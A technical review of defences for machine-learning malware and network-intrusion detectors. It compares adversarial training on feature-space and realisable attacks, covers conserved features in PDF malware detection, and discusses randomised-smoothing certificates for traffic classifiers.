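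On botnet data, training on PGD examples, which take little compute to generate, fully protected all three neural networks from FENCE, even though none of the PGD examples satisfied the rules for this data. (The paper's results table gives 100%, but one passage gives 99.70%.) Training on PGD also reduced performance on unaltered traffic less than training on FENCE did. For Virut, the chance that the network ranked a random malicious row above a random benign one was 0.80 before hardening, 0.79 after training on PGD and 0.72 after training on FENCE.

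However, this shows resistance to an attack on rows, not to altered botnet traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that FENCE's rows can always be turned into traffic, but they did not do this in their experiment. FENCE also follows the network's gradients, so a network with misleading gradients could resist it without being robust. MOEVA, which needs no gradients, would have been a useful second test.

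On Windows malware, training on examples that take little compute to make had almost no effect. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained a Random Forest detector on examples made from 1,500 malicious programs. MOEVA's examples satisfied every rule they had written for the data, but training on them made the detector slightly worse, at 75.75%. Using 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 changed nothing. Satisfying the rules therefore did not determine whether training helped, since invalid examples had helped with botnets and valid ones did not help with malware.

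### Direction and distance

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the different outcomes by how closely the cheap changes resembled the realistic ones. They compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also defined a measure of distance called aggressiveness,

D(x, x′) / D(x, n),

where x′ is the adversarial example and n is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A value of 1 means that the attack moved the input as far as that example.

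| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (reviews and tweets) | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Botnets | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Windows malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The features the attacks changed fit the same pattern. On the Neris data, PGD and FENCE both changed the number of bytes sent over port 443 the most. On malware, AIMED changed many features describing the functions a program imports, while MOEVA changed only byte frequencies.

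This explanation fits the malware result well. AIMED moved the rows about 2,000 times as far as PGD did, so its changes lay far outside the region the forest had trained on. The explanation is less convincing for text and botnets. The directions were about equally similar in both domains, yet training protected the text classifier only partially and the botnet classifier fully. FENCE also moved rows about four times as far as PGD on two of the three botnets, which is hard to describe as similar aggressiveness.

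The malware experiment also differed from the botnet one in ways unrelated to realism. PGD generated its examples using a separate neural network, not the forest. Dyrmishi and colleagues added a fixed set of examples to the forest's training data, whereas they trained the botnet networks on new examples in every round.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) avoided both problems in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* by running PGD against the neural network they were training and generating new examples throughout. Training on these examples reduced PGD's success rate from 100% to as low as 3.2%, but gave no protection against MalGuise, which reroutes a program's function calls through added code without changing what the program does. Training on programs that MalGuise had altered reduced that attack's success rate from 13% to 5.1%. The resulting detectors remained fully vulnerable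 to PGD, but that matters less because the feature rows PGD produces need not correspond to any program.

### Features an attacker has to keep

Sometimes a small correction makes feature-space training much more useful. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, studied detectors of malicious PDF files. Their main realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file, and runs the result in a sandbox to check that it is still malicious. Their feature-space attack looks for a row x that minimises

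f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²,

where f is the detector's score for "malicious" and x₀ is the original row. A smaller λ allows larger changes. After each round of attacks, they added the new rows to the training data, retrained the detector and attacked it again.

The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files EvadeML failed to get past each detector:

| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space training | Feature-space training with conserved features fixed | Training on EvadeML |
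|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, binary | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

SL2013 and its successor Hidost record which paths exist through a file's tree of objects. PDFRate uses the file's contents and metadata, such as its size and keyword counts. Ordinary feature-space training fully protected the numerical version of PDFRate, but EvadeML still got 38 files past SL2013 and 30 past Hidost. The binary version of PDFRate, which records only whether each value is zero, resisted EvadeML without any hardening.

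A conserved feature is one that an attacker can't change by itself without breaking the malware. For example, if a malicious script runs when someone opens the file, the path to the script has to stay. Tong and colleagues identified 8 such features among SL2013's 6,087 and 7 among Hidost's 961. Holding them fixed during feature-space training raised SL2013's result from 62 to 87 and Hidost's from 70 to 100.

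A likely reason is that an unrestricted attack can make a row look benign by deleting the path to the script. Training on that row makes the detector rely less on the path, even though the malware needs it. If the attack has to keep the path, it changes other features instead, and the detector learns to rely on the path.

The defender still has to choose the right features. Holding only the JavaScript-related features fixed, as an expert might, raised SL2013's result to 100 but gave Hidost only 53, worse than holding none fixed. Only 3 of the 8 features that a standard statistical method chose for SL2013 were conserved. Features that separate malware from benign files in existing data are often easy for an attacker to change.

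Ordinary feature-space training also reduced accuracy on unaltered files. Hidost detected noticeably less malware at false-positive rates below 1%, where a detector that sees mostly benign files has to operate. SL2013 and binary PDFRate had a similar loss, and holding the conserved features fixed recovered much of it. This supports the idea that training on unrealisable examples can reduce accuracy.

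Detectors hardened on a single realistic attack, EvadeML, often failed against other attacks. Mimicry+, which makes a malicious file resemble the files that the detector scores as most benign, largely evaded the numerical PDFRate hardened on EvadeML. The version hardened in feature space stayed robust. This is good evidence for the containment argument, because the wider set of simulated changes covered an attack that the detector was not trained on.

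Most of the detectors hardened on EvadeML missed every example from MalGAN, an attack that adds features to a row, while those trained with conserved features held fixed caught them all. But Tong and colleagues did not turn MalGAN's rows into PDF files, so this shows only that feature-space training protects against another feature-space attack.

Attackers can hide even conserved features from the program that extracts them. Tong and colleagues wrote names such as "JavaScript" in a hexadecimal code that the PDF format allows but PDFRate's extraction program did not recognise. A detector that used only the conserved features missed every file, but one that used all the features, and had trained with the conserved ones fixed, still caught 98%.

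Tong and colleagues define conserved features only for binary columns. Most flow features are numerical, so a network detector would probably need limits instead, such as the lowest packet rate at which a flood still overloads a server.

### Training on realisable traffic

Jin and Apostolaki compared training on realisable and unrealisable examples of network traffic. They generated the realisable ones with PANTS, which uses a solver to find packet sequences. They trained each classifier normally, then repeatedly added PANTS's examples to the data and trained it further. They also added packet sequences that had failed to fool the classifier, because these tend to lie close to the decision boundary.

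This made the classifiers 52.7% more robust on average against PANTS, Amoeba and BAP. The figure must be a relative reduction in attack success, since BAP's median success rate was only about 10% beforehand. Training on Amoeba's examples improved robustness by 21.8% on average.

Jin and Apostolaki report that the extra training did not reduce accuracy, which is roughly right. Across four models, accuracy at recognising mobile apps ranged from 76.7% to 82.1% before the training and from 74.0% to 81.4% afterwards. On VPN traffic, the lowest accuracy fell from 89.0% to 86.0%.

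Standard adversarial training, which replaces every training example with a PGD version, also made the app classifiers harder to fool but reduced their accuracy. When Jin and Apostolaki instead added PGD's examples to the original data, as they had with PANTS's, accuracy stayed about the same but robustness did not improve. This is a fairer comparison with PANTS because only the examples differ.

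Realistic traffic was not enough by itself either. NetShare generates synthetic traffic that resembles real traffic but is not designed to fool a classifier. Adding the same amount of this traffic hardly improved robustness.

Some of the protection held against stronger attackers. After training on PANTS's examples, a simple neural network was 72% more robust against an attacker who could delay, pad and add twice as much as the attacker in training, and could also split packets. But on Android malware, McFadden and colleagues found that protection weakened as the attacker could make more changes that the defender had not trained on.

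They also found that the quality of the search matters even when the available changes stay the same. Training on examples from their own attack, REPLICANT, kept the success rates of two white-box attacks below 17%. Training on examples from an older attack left the detector over five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT, even though both attacks produce realisable apps.

### Guarantees about packets

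Tests of a hardened detector cover only the attacks that somebody ran. Certification instead proves that no change within a stated set can alter the detector's output. A common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. Suppose the random changes are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the most common label has a probability p above one half. Then no change δ can alter the smoothed label as long as

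‖δ‖₂ ≤ σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, the certified radius is about 0.32.

The value of p comes from a limited number of samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains that the guarantee also covers only whether the label will stay the same, not whether it is right. If the detector already labels a malicious flow benign, the certificate applies to that wrong label too.

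Distances between rows are a poor basis for guarantees about traffic. Delaying the last packet of the example flow by a minute moves its row almost 20 times as far as the certified radius above. This weakness let Liu and colleagues evade BARS with NetMasquerade, and Jin and Apostolaki criticise BARS's feature-space guarantees for the same reason.

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, tried to match the certificate to the attacker by adding noise only to features that the attacker directly controls. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this reduced the share of flows for which the method gave no answer from 68% to 8%. Most of the gain came from training the model on the kind of noise used for certification. Adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen features worked almost as well.

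Li's certificate applies only if every feature it does not cover stays fixed, including those the attacker influences indirectly. Adding a packet changes the packet count, which the certificate covers, but usually also changes the average gap between packets, which must stay fixed. Even a small change in that gap puts the altered flow outside the certified set.

*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by certifying changes to the packets. Feature extraction and the classifier together form one function that takes packets and returns a label. Smoothing needs only that function's outputs, so it works even though no gradient passes through the extraction program. A guarantee about packets also covers any side-effect features, because the function computes them from the packets.

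CertTA's guarantee covers padding, delays and inserted dummy packets in combination. If there were instead one certificate for delays of up to 50 milliseconds and another for up to two extra packets, neither would apply to a flow with both changes. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about inputs that mix continuous and discrete values, and derives a joint certificate for them.

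Yan and colleagues tested CertTA on six traffic classifiers and two datasets, against three attacks including Amoeba. They report that it gives much stronger guarantees than BARS and two other methods, with very little loss of performance on unaltered traffic.

Smoothing requires much more computation because the classifier has to label many copies of each flow. Li's method uses 220 copies, 200 of them to estimate p. Even if all 200 get the same label, the certified radius is only about 0.46 when σ is 0.25. More copies would allow a larger radius but take longer to label, which is a serious drawback on a busy network.

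An attacker can also pad, delay or add more than the certificate allows. Yan and colleagues therefore combine CertTA with an anomaly detector. Changes within the certificate's limits don't alter the label, and larger ones may make the traffic unusual enough for the detector to flag. They report consistently high defence rates against weak and strong versions of the three attacks. The combination could still miss a change that exceeds the certificate's limits but looks normal to the detector, such as a long delay on a network where long delays are common.
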